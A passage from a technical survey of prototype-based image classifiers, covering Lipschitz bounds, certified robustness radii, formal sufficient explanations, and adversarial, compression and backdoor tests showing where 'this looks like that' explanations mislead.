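| MNIST | 100 | 4.1 | 0.021 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0 | 0.200 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2 | 0.081 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40.1 | 0.034 | 67.0 |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3 | 0.103 | 76.4 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55.1 | 0.041 | 66.5 |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13.1 | 0.023 | 30.7 |

Even if every sampled pair met the limit, the network could still exceed it elsewhere, because random noise rarely points in the direction of greatest stretch. A short calculation shows how much the samples miss. Suppose φ is roughly linear around an image, and its Jacobian turns n input numbers into k output numbers. In a random direction, the average squared stretch ratio is the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values divided by n. At most k of these values are above zero, and none exceeds the largest, s. The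 average squared ratio is therefore at most k · s²/n, so

s ≥ √(n/k) · (average stretch ratio).

The MNIST network turns 784 numbers into 16, so the greatest stretch is at least √49, or 7, times the sampled average. For the CIFAR-10 network, which turns 3,072 numbers into 64, the factor is about 6.9. The sampled averages of 0.028 and 0.081 therefore imply a greatest stretch around a typical training image of at least about 0.20 on MNIST and 0.56 on CIFAR-10. Using 0.032 instead of these values would make the radius at least 6 times too large on MNIST and 17 times too large on CIFAR-10. These figures are approximate because the noise may be too large for φ to behave linearly, but they show why even a perfect score on sampled pairs would prove little.

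Khan and colleagues therefore describe their robustness results as empirical. Brau and colleagues distinguish empirical from provable robustness more generally. A network can be hard to fool even if no one can prove it, and a classifier with a tiny provable radius can still be easy to fool.

The product bound, calculated from the trained network's weights, would give a valid limit on L. The resulting radius might be very small, but it would hold in every direction.

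### A network with a built-in limit

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by construction, the composition theorem applies with L = 1. The hypothesis margin of a nearest-prototype classifier on top of such a network is then a certified radius for the input, and it takes one forward pass to compute.

LipNeXt, the network by Hu and colleagues, has this built-in limit but classifies with linear scores instead of prototypes. Trained without generated images, it certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and has an ordinary accuracy of 85.0%. GLVQ with the noise-based penalty has an ordinary accuracy of 76.5%, and the C&W attack fools it with changes that average 0.194. No attack within the 0.14 radius can succeed on a certified image, whereas 0.194 is the average size of attacks that did succeed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the built-in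 limit, because this LipNeXt has 256 million parameters and the GLVQ network has only three convolutional layers.

A fixed L does not ensure a large margin. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Both versions have L = 1, so the difference in certified accuracy comes from the margins. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

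Brau and colleagues therefore recommend a training loss with a specific target margin. For a target radius r, their example penalises any image whose correct score leads the next highest by less than √2 · L · r. An equivalent loss for a nearest-prototype classifier would penalise any image with d⁻ − d⁺ less than 2 · L · r, where d⁺ and d⁻ are the distances to the nearest right-class and wrong-class prototypes. The GLVQ loss sets no minimum margin because it depends only on the ratio of the two distances. Distances of 0.02 and 0.05 give the same loss as distances of 2 and 5, although the margin is a hundred times smaller.

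### A limit from averaging over noise

Pautov and colleagues prove a limit without changing the network's layers. They study few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns to recognise new classes from a few labelled examples of each. The prototype of a class is the average representation of its examples, and the classifier picks the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's representation.

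Their method rescales every representation f(x) to length 1 and then averages it over many noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = average of f(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Moving x slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the average g cannot change quickly even if f does. Pautov and colleagues prove that g has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. With σ = 1, a distance of 0.4 from g(x) to the class boundary gives an input radius of about 0.5.

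The method cannot average over all possible noise, so it estimates g from samples and calculates a confidence interval. The experiments start with 1,000 samples per image and allow up to 500,000. With five classes and the standard settings, the stated chance of an error in the certificate is about 0.6%. The method gives no answer if the samples leave it unclear which prototype is closest, which happened for roughly 1% to 3% of images across three datasets. Certification took about 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

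The printed formula for the distance to the boundary contains an error. If the two closest prototypes are c₁ and c₂, the correct distance is

(‖g(x) − c₂‖² − ‖g(x) − c₁‖²) / (2 · ‖c₂ − c₁‖),

but the paper squares the last length, both in the theorem and in the algorithm. For prototypes 0.5 apart and an input exactly on one of them, the correct distance is 0.25 and the printed formula gives 0.5. It overstates the distance whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart, so any radius calculated with it could be too large.

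Using only the two closest prototypes can also overstate the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose c₁ is at 0 on a line, the representation is at 2, and two wrong-class prototypes are at −3 and 7.1. The prototype at −3 is slightly closer to the representation, but its boundary with c₁ is 3.5 away, while the boundary between c₁ and the prototype at 7.1 is only 1.55 away. A valid certificate must take the smallest boundary distance over all wrong classes. The hypothesis margin avoids this problem because the closest wrong-class prototype always gives the smallest value.

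With these corrections, the method gives a limit on L that covers every direction, which the noise-based penalty does not. However, the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network.

### Other prototype models that limit their network

Several other models limit how far their network can stretch inputs but do not use the limit to compute a certified radius. One is DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (2024) lists spectral normalisation and DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty among the popular ways to preserve distances in such models.

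A radius for DUQ would also have to account for the matrix W_c that it applies to the representation for each class c. An input change of length δ alters the distance to that class's centre by at most ‖W_c‖ · L · δ. If class a is closest, class b therefore cannot overtake it as long as

δ < (d_b − d_a) / (L · (‖W_a‖ + ‖W_b‖)),

where d_a and d_b are the distances to the two centres. The safe radius is the smallest such value over all other classes. DUQ's gradient penalty cannot supply the L in this formula, because it acts on the total class score at training inputs and proves no limit on φ.

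*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a prototype model for tabular security data, such as the properties of a suspected phishing site. Each prototype has a learned mask that selects some of the features. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant encodes the selected features, and the model compares the result with the prototype. The limit is meant to keep both representations and explanations stable, but the paper does not derive a safe distance for the input.

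On the phishing data, they compared XSEC with ProtoPNet, a part-prototype network that they adapted from images to tables. The figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

| Limit on change to each feature | XSEC, FGSM | ProtoPNet, FGSM | XSEC, PGD | ProtoPNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 28.4 | 14.7 | 38.2 |
| 0.3 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 52.2 | 84.2 |

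XSEC was more robust in every comparison except against FGSM at the largest perturbation limit. The two models differ in their masks and architecture as well as in the Lipschitz limit, so the results do not show how much the Lipschitz limit contributed. XSEC was less accurate on unaltered phishing data, at 93.9% compared with 96.3% for the other model.

A certified radius for XSEC would have to account for the function that turns a distance d into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + e)), where e is a small positive constant. This function can be very steep near a prototype. If e is 0.0001, its slope reaches about 100 at a distance of 0.01, so a small movement of the representation can change the score considerably.

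## What a prototype explanation asserts and what can be proved about it

Networks such as XSEC and ProtoPNet use their prototypes both to make predictions and to explain them. They show the user the prototypes closest to the input, in the form "this looks like that". Such an explanation describes the network's calculations, which anyone with the network can check. It also suggests that the input and the prototype look alike, which is much harder to establish.

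### A decoder that draws the prototype

The digit classifier of Li and colleagues has an encoder φ and a decoder g. It computes the squared distance from φ(x) to each of its 15 learned prototypes. For each digit, it sums these distances using learned weights, then converts the ten sums into probabilities with softmax. To explain a prediction, it shows the user the decoded image of each prototype beside its distance from φ(x). The classifier's accuracy on MNIST was 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity.

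The largest weights are negative because they multiply distances. A large distance from the prototype that looks like a 4 greatly lowers an image's score for the digit 4. The network therefore works largely by elimination. Li and colleagues list the distances for one image of a 6, and its three closest prototypes, at 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, all look like sixes. Multiplying the listed distances by the published weights gives a score of about 24 for the digit 6 and about 10 for the runner-up, 0. The three sixes lower the score for 6 by about 9 points, and the other 12 prototypes raise it by about 34. The network therefore classifies the image as a 6 because it is far from the prototypes of other digits and close enough to the sixes to lose few points. "It is a 6 because it is close to these sixes" is only a loose summary of this calculation.

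A drawing also may not show how the network uses its prototype. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) are more negative than its weight for 2 (−2.69). In another experiment, the network learned to classify pictures of cars by viewing angle and ignore their colour. Every decoded prototype had the same average colour, but a user who saw only one of them could not tell that colour was irrelevant.

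The decoder does provide a link from representations back to images. For a prototype p, the triangle inequality gives

‖x − g(p)‖ ≤ ‖x − g(φ(x))‖ + ‖g(φ(x)) − g(p)‖.

The first term on the right is the reconstruction error for x, which a user can measure. The second is at most the decoder's Lipschitz constant times ‖φ(x) − p‖. If both the error and the constant are small, an input whose representation is near the prototype must resemble the drawing pixel by pixel. Li and colleagues argue more loosely that a continuous decoder should turn close vectors into similar images, and they don't bound the constant. Their average squared reconstruction error on training digits was 4.22, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.05. An image can therefore differ from the drawing by more than 1.58, a common limit for attacks on MNIST, even if its representation coincides with the prototype.

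### How ProtoPNet compares parts of an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, dropped the decoder because it failed to produce realistic pictures of natural scenes. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of an image with parts of training images:

1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 patch representations has 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
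2. For each prototype, the network measures the distance d to every patch representation and converts it into a similarity score with the formula given for XSEC, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is the small constant.
3. It keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. It computes each class score as a weighted sum of the prototype scores.

Even the similarity score is far from proportional to the representation distance. If ε is 0.0001, the score is about 9.2 at d² = 0, 2.4 at d² = 0.1 and 0.7 at d² = 1. Moving a patch representation from the prototype to a distance of 0.32 lowers the score by 6.8, while moving it on to a distance of 1 lowers it by only another 1.7.

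The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. Training has three stages. The first adds two terms to cross-entropy, one that pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of its own class and one that pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage, projection, replaces each learned prototype with the nearest patch representation from a training image of the same class. The third adjusts only the final layer's weights and drives most of those connecting a prototype to other classes towards zero. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than the corresponding ordinary network's, and sometimes higher.

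Projection turns every prototype into an example prototype linked to a real photograph. To show which part of the photograph matters, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the image. It uses cubic interpolation, according to *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). The program then draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of values in the resulting heat map.

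Chen and colleagues work through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The three prototypes they display for that species contribute as follows:

| Displayed prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |

The winning species receives 32.7 points in total, compared with 16.9 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The three displayed prototypes supply only about half of the 32.7 points. If ε is 0.0001, the wing is three times as far from its prototype as the head is from its own (0.11 against 0.04), but the wing's score is only a third lower.

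### What the network computes and what the reader infers

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. Its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two hold by construction. In the woodpecker example, anyone can recompute the distances, scores and points and confirm that they produced the prediction. The third depends on what people see in the prototypes.

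A reader who sees the bird's head beside the head of a training bird will probably infer that the score is high because the heads look alike. That inference is justified only if patches with nearby representations also look alike. An upper bound on the stretch ratio does not guarantee this, because it allows patches that look completely different to have nearby representations. *This Looks Like That… Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) calls this mismatch a "semantic gap".

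A lower bound in pixel distance would not prove what the explanation asserts either, because two photographs of the same bird's head in different poses do not match pixel by pixel.

The training objective can widen the gap because it pulls patches towards a prototype when they share a label, whether or not they look alike. *PIP-Net* (2023) illustrates this with clip-art pictures that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to another if they contain neither. ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both objects. The explanation for a picture of a dog might then show a sun, even though every number in the explanation was correct.

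Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for the reader's inference. They report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same feature, but they give examples rather than a measured rate. The patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Their evidence comes from ordinary photographs, whereas later attacks and user studies test the inference under harder conditions.

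The score can depend on pixels outside the box on the photograph, although a reader might infer otherwise. Convolutional layers repeatedly combine neighbouring positions, so a patch representation can draw on pixels far outside its own grid cell. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) goes further and argues that ProtoPNet and its successors localise to the entire image, contrary to their heat maps. A change in the background could then alter the score for the "head".

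### What the projection theorem protects

Projection moves the prototypes after the network has learned to use them, which could change its predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Take an image that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let b be its position before projection, a its position afterwards, and z the image's patch representation nearest to b. The theorem assumes that, for some δ between 0 and 1:

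- z is also the patch representation nearest to a;
- for prototypes of the correct class, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1 + δ) − 1) · ‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1 − δ);
- for prototypes of other classes, ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ · ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ);
- every class has the same number m of prototypes, each with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

Projection then lowers the correct class's score by at most

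Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and raises any other class's score by at most Δ. The prediction stays the same if the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ.

These conditions are demanding. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by at most 22% of its distance to the image's nearest patch, so a closer prototype may move less. The condition on the weights fails at the first projection, when the weights for other classes are still −0.5. The bound is also loose. With ten prototypes per class, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 for any δ, so the theorem requires a lead of more than 13 points even if the prototypes barely move. In the woodpecker example, the lead over the red-cockaded species was 15.9.

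The theorem holds the image fixed and moves the prototypes, the same case the hypothesis margin was originally designed for. It shows that replacing learned vectors with real patches need not change a confident prediction. It does not bound the effect of changing the image, and it does not depend on visual similarity.

### Sets of facts that guarantee the prediction

The displayed prototypes supply only part of a class score, so they may not determine the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) look for explanations that do determine it. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's representation such that every image for which those facts hold gets the same class.

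Their example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Royal wins by 115 points to 47. An explanation that shows only the top prototype tells us that the royal beak scores 8 and that no other prototype scores higher. These facts do not guarantee that royal wins. If the emperor beak scored 6 and the neck patch 7, both facts would still hold, but emperor would win by 137 to 115.

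Adding the second-highest-scoring prototype to the explanation is enough to guarantee the prediction. The explanation then lists scores of 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the neck patch, so every other prototype must score between 0 and 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and the back and belly each score 3, and the crest scores 0. Emperor then has 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and royal has 15 + 80 = 95, so royal wins whatever the unlisted scores are. The neck patch counts against royal, so an explanation that showed only supporting evidence would leave it out.

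The same procedure works for any number of classes. It adds prototypes in descending order of score until the predicted class beats every rival, even in the worst case for the predicted class. Because class scores are weighted sums, we can find the worst case against each rival by giving each unlisted prototype its highest possible score if it favours the rival and its lowest if it favours the predicted class.

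A second procedure lists distances between individual patches and prototypes, and uses geometry to bound the distances it doesn't list. Suppose a patch representation is 1 unit from prototype A, and prototype B is 5 units from A. By the triangle inequality, the patch is between 4 and 6 units from B, so its similarity score for B is between about 0.03 and 0.06. These bounds apply only to that patch, and any of the other 48 could still match B closely, so the list needs at least one distance for every patch.

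Knowing the distances to two prototypes can narrow the range further, because the patch must lie where the spheres around them meet. If prototypes A and B are 6 units apart and the patch is 5 units from each, the patch is 4 units from their midpoint. Suppose a third prototype is 10 units from that midpoint and equally far from A and B. The triangle inequality with A alone puts the patch between 5.4 and 15.4 units from the third prototype, while using both distances narrows this to between 6 and 14.

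The printed formula for the centre of this intersection always places it on B's side of A, which is sometimes wrong. For example, if A and B are 3 units apart and the patch is 2 units from A and 5 from B, the patch lies on the opposite side of A from B, and the formula places the centre 4 units from its true position. Starting from the prototype farther from the patch avoids the error.

### How large the sufficient sets are

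Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of facts needed for four of the datasets. The "scores" columns use the first procedure, and the "distances" columns use the triangle inequality.

| Dataset | Scores, correct predictions | Scores, errors | Distances, correct predictions | Distances, errors |
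|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Oxford Pet | 67.9 | 122.8 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

For misclassified birds, the second procedure had to list every possible pair of the 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes. Incorrect predictions needed more facts than correct ones in every row, so Soria and colleagues suggest using the number of facts as a sign of uncertainty.

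The average number of scores needed exceeded ten on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations made of the ten highest-scoring prototypes are misleading for these networks. The averages alone do not establish this, since most correctly classified cars could need fewer than ten scores even though their average is 12.3. The conclusion is more plausible for birds, where the average is 217.

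They also attribute the large sets to the networks rather than to their method. The method probably contributes, because it lets every unlisted score take its worst value at once, a combination that perhaps no real image could produce. A tighter analysis might find smaller sets.

The original method assumes straight-line distance, but many newer prototype networks compare directions instead. Moffett, Willard and colleagues found that this change makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings (*Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*). In August 2026, Soria, Grastien and colleagues extended the method to networks that compare directions (*Beyond L2*). Angles obey the triangle inequality, even though their cosines do not. If a patch is 20 degrees from prototype A, and A is 90 degrees from prototype B, the patch is between 70 and 110 degrees from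 B.

The size of the sufficient sets varies widely between designs. These are the averages for birds, using the first procedure:

| Network | How it differs from ProtoPNet | Accuracy (%) | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | – | 83.9 | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Each prototype has its own width | 81.4 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | Subtracts a prototype's average score over the image | 82.5 | 67 |
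| TesNet | Compares directions | 86.8 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | Each patch's scores sum to 1; few non-zero weights | 82.7 | 18 |

PIP-Net's sets are small partly because most of its prototypes have no effect on a given class. They average 18 scores, but the standard deviation is 38, so some images need far more. TesNet is the most accurate of the five models and needs fewer than a fifth as many scores as ProtoPNet, so on this dataset a model can have smaller sets without being less accurate.

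### From representations back to images

The proof behind an abductive latent explanation covers every image for which the listed facts hold exactly. If a barely visible change lowers the royal beak's score from 8 to 7.99, one of the facts is false and the proof no longer applies, even though the class may stay the same. The facts can also all hold for an image that looks nothing like a penguin, and the proof then guarantees that the network will classify it as a royal penguin.

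To cover small changes to the image, an explanation needs some tolerance in the similarity scores and a limit on how much the network stretches distances. In the penguin example, royal leads by 68 points. If every similarity score changes by at most t, the lead shrinks by at most (10 + 10 + 2 + 10 + 15) · t = 47t, so royal stays ahead as long as t is below about 1.45. At the maximum slope of about 100 given earlier for ε = 0.0001, each patch representation can therefore move about 0.0145 without changing the class. If each patch representation moves at most L times as far as the image does, the image can change by 0.0145/L. Neither paper on abductive latent explanations gives such an L. Even with L = 1, the radius would be about a tenth of the 0.14 at which Hu and colleagues certify LipNeXt.

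## Tests in which prototype explanations mislead

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a prototype explanation is understandable only if a ProtoPNet represents two image patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They tested ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species and found some patches that only the network treated as similar and others that only a person would.

### A bird's head matched to its stomach

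The first test starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. Hoffmann and colleagues then searched for small pixel changes, at most 8/255 per colour value, that would raise the prototype's similarity somewhere else, such as the stomach, and lower it on the head. Afterwards the head prototype matched the stomach with a very high score, and the model still predicted the correct species.

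To measure how often this attack works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks and tried it on the five highest-scoring prototypes for each photograph. They counted a success if at least one of the five then scored higher in a new place than in its original one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with an 18-layer network and 93.0% with a 34-layer one. The success rate for a single prototype chosen in advance may be lower.

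In the test by Hoffmann and colleagues, a stomach's score for the head prototype rises sharply after a change to the image that a person cannot see. A stomach does not look like a head, so a high score does not imply visible likeness. Hoffmann and colleagues present the test only as a refutation of that implication, but it also counts against the assumption that images that look alike get similar scores, since the stomach looks the same before and after the change.

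The match can move without changing the class because the classifier uses only a prototype's highest patch score, not the patch's location. If the head prototype scores 5 on the head before the attack and 5 on the stomach afterwards, it contributes the same amount to the classification, and only the box marking the match on the photograph moves.

A limit on the stretch ratio would have to be very strict to prevent this. Changing every value in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels by 8/255 moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2. With the similarity formula given earlier and ε = 0.0001, a patch representation scores 0.7 at distance 1 from a prototype and 4 at distance 0.14. An attack that moves the photograph the full 12.2 therefore needs a stretch ratio of only about 0.07 to raise the score from 0.7 to 4, so even a Lipschitz constant of 1 would not rule it out.

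Adversarial training cut the success rate from 99.5% to 34.0% for the smaller network and from 93.0% to 27.0% for the larger one. But it also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the smaller network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the larger one.

### Compression artefacts as hidden evidence

The second test uses JPEG compression, so it needs no search for a harmful change. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint artefacts in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A similar mixture could arise by accident when a dataset combines several sources.

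They then took compressed test images that the network classified correctly, noted the highest-scoring prototype for each, and measured that prototype's score again on the uncompressed version. In their examples, the scores dropped sharply. Different prototypes also scored highest, so the network had not simply scaled all its scores down. The two versions look almost the same to a person, so visible likeness does not guarantee a high score either.

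The table gives accuracy on two test sets. In the "mixed" set, images of the same 100 species are compressed as in training. In the "clean" set, no images have this extra compression. The last two columns are for networks trained with a remedy that gives every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

| Network | Mixed (%) | Clean (%) | Mixed, with remedy (%) | Clean, with remedy (%) |
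|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

Half the species have identical images in both test sets, so all the accuracy lost without the remedy was lost on the other half. If the networks were equally accurate on both halves in the mixed set, their accuracy on the 100 affected species fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18% once the artefacts were gone. The networks evidently used the artefacts to recognise these species, but the explanations showed only a box around part of a bird.

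The remedy shrinks the gap between the test sets to less than two percentage points. It reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, to within two points of an ordinary ProtoPNet's. Similarity scores also become steadier, though not completely stable. But the remedy works only for artefacts that the developer has thought of.

### When the nearest prototype belongs to another class

In the digit classifier of Li and colleagues, the explanation can point to the wrong class even when the prediction is right. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) changed pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for changes that moved a digit's representation away from the prototypes of its own class and towards those of other classes, without changing the predicted class.

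Before the attack, one handwritten 2 lay 0.23 from a prototype of a 2. Afterwards, both prototypes of a 2 were more than 1.1 away and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still labelled the image a 2. Zheng and colleagues list distances for five such digits, and after the attack four of them are nearest to a prototype of a wrong class. The fifth, a 7, is still nearest to a prototype of a 7, though their text doesn't mention this exception. Before the attack, nearly all digits in the test set were closer to prototypes of their own class than to those of other classes. Afterwards, the distances to the right class and to the closest wrong class had almost the same distribution.

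The mismatch is possible because the network works largely by elimination. A nearest-prototype classifier would have labelled the altered 2 a 0.

Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to a stability condition that covers only part of the model. Self-explaining models, a family that includes the digit classifier, compute features h(x) that a person is meant to understand and weights θ(x) that say how much each feature counts. The condition is

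‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

for inputs x′ near x. In the digit classifier, h(x) is the list of distances to the prototypes and the weights are fixed after training. The left-hand side is therefore always zero, and the classifier passes with L = 0. But the condition does not limit how far h(x) moves when the pixels change. The missing requirement is an upper bound on the stretch from x to h(x), which Zheng and colleagues propose for future work.

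A decoded prototype can mislead even when nobody attacks the network. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, trained a similar network to separate zeros from all other digits, using four fixed prototypes copied from a deeper network. The network reached 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros. But when the researchers converted that prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, "other digits" received 66%.

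The network still classified all 12 zeros correctly. An image very close to a prototype has a distance near zero, so that prototype adds almost nothing to either class score, and the other three prototypes determine the prediction. A user who sees only the picture of a 0 would wrongly conclude that closeness to it is evidence for the class 0.

García-Cuesta and colleagues also froze randomly chosen vectors as prototypes and trained a ten-class network around them. Accuracy was comparable, and the decoder again produced sharp digits. We can therefore infer from a sharp picture that the encoder and decoder have adapted to the prototype's position in representation space, but we learn little about how the classifier uses it. These are small experiments on MNIST, and the misleading 0 is a single example, though the researchers call it representative.

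### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT and kept the test images unchanged. ProtoViT is a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, and it compares small groups of patches by the direction of their feature vectors. After training it on birds, they exchanged each prototype for the most similar patches they found in a set of car photographs, then retrained the final layer. They also took replacements from photographs of bird species outside the original dataset. The table gives accuracy on the original 200 species.

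| Transformer | Original prototypes (%) | Other bird species (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

In one prototype explanation, a bird's eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. The score is the sum of four cosines, so the average cosine was about 0.81. Neither photograph had been altered, so even in ordinary images, two things can have close representations without looking alike.

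The loss of accuracy can be small because the encoder had still learned from birds, and the final layer needs only similarity scores that differ between species. The car patches can supply these scores by serving as fixed reference points. High accuracy therefore does not show that the prototypes depict anything relevant to the classes.

People may not notice when a prototype explanation is misleading. Baniecki and Biecek warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to see a resemblance when one expects it. A match between a black wing and a black car door can seem plausible, particularly when the explanation shows only small patches.

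PIP-Net is safe from this form of replacement because it does not project its prototypes onto training patches. Baniecki and Biecek instead planted hidden triggers in it, which are small marks that make the network change its prediction. Planting a trigger requires influence over training. The networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

In one version of the attack, marking an image changed the prediction in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, while the explanation stayed close to the original. In another version, the explanation could change freely and sometimes showed convincing but irrelevant evidence for the new class. Marking an image then changed the prediction in 78% to 97% of cases. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by at most 6.4 percentage points, and by at most 2.4 with the most modern of the three networks.

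These rates measure how often predictions changed, not how often people were fooled. The evidence that explanations hid the mark is a numerical comparison of representations, along with selected examples. In some failed attacks, the explanation did highlight the mark. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand would not reveal the trigger, because the images that illustrate them contain no marks. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features that people have labelled, to resist these attacks better, but they did not test this.

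### What people see in matched patches

Measuring how often ordinary explanations show a visible likeness requires human judges. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, recruited participants online to evaluate six part-prototype networks trained on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. Participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of its subject, and whether the patch it matched in a new image showed the same thing. In a third task, they saw an explanation and guessed which class the network had chosen.

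| Network | Prototype acceptable (%) | Matched patch similar (%) | Class guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

For every network, participants judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar, even though the researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction. The exact percentages may depend on the layout, which showed two matches side by side and let people choose one, both or neither. Participants might have rejected a match they would have accepted on its own because the one beside it was better.

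People could nevertheless guess ProtoPNet's prediction 96% of the time. The explanations gave each prototype's class number and relative score, so a participant could predict the decision by adding up the scores for each class, without seeing why any two patches matched. The task also included only images for which the ten highest-scoring prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. This held for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

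The marked region can also mislead, since pixels outside it can affect the score. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* compares ProtoPNet's heat maps with maps based on which pixels can actually affect each patch representation. The test starts from a random image and restores the original pixels in the order in which a map ranks them. With a good map, the prototype's original score should return quickly. In a network whose patch representations each depend on about 10% of the image, recovering the score took 84.1% of the pixels with ProtoPNet's type of map and 13.0% with a map based on the true dependencies. Restricting the patches this much lowered accuracy to 75.3%, compared with 79.8% for a network whose patches depend on about half the image.

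*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) gives each class fixed prototype directions at right angles to one another and makes prototypes compete for each position in the image. Like earlier designs, it locates a match by rescaling its grid position to the size of the photograph, which does not account for pixels elsewhere that affect the representation.

### Newer networks under stability tests

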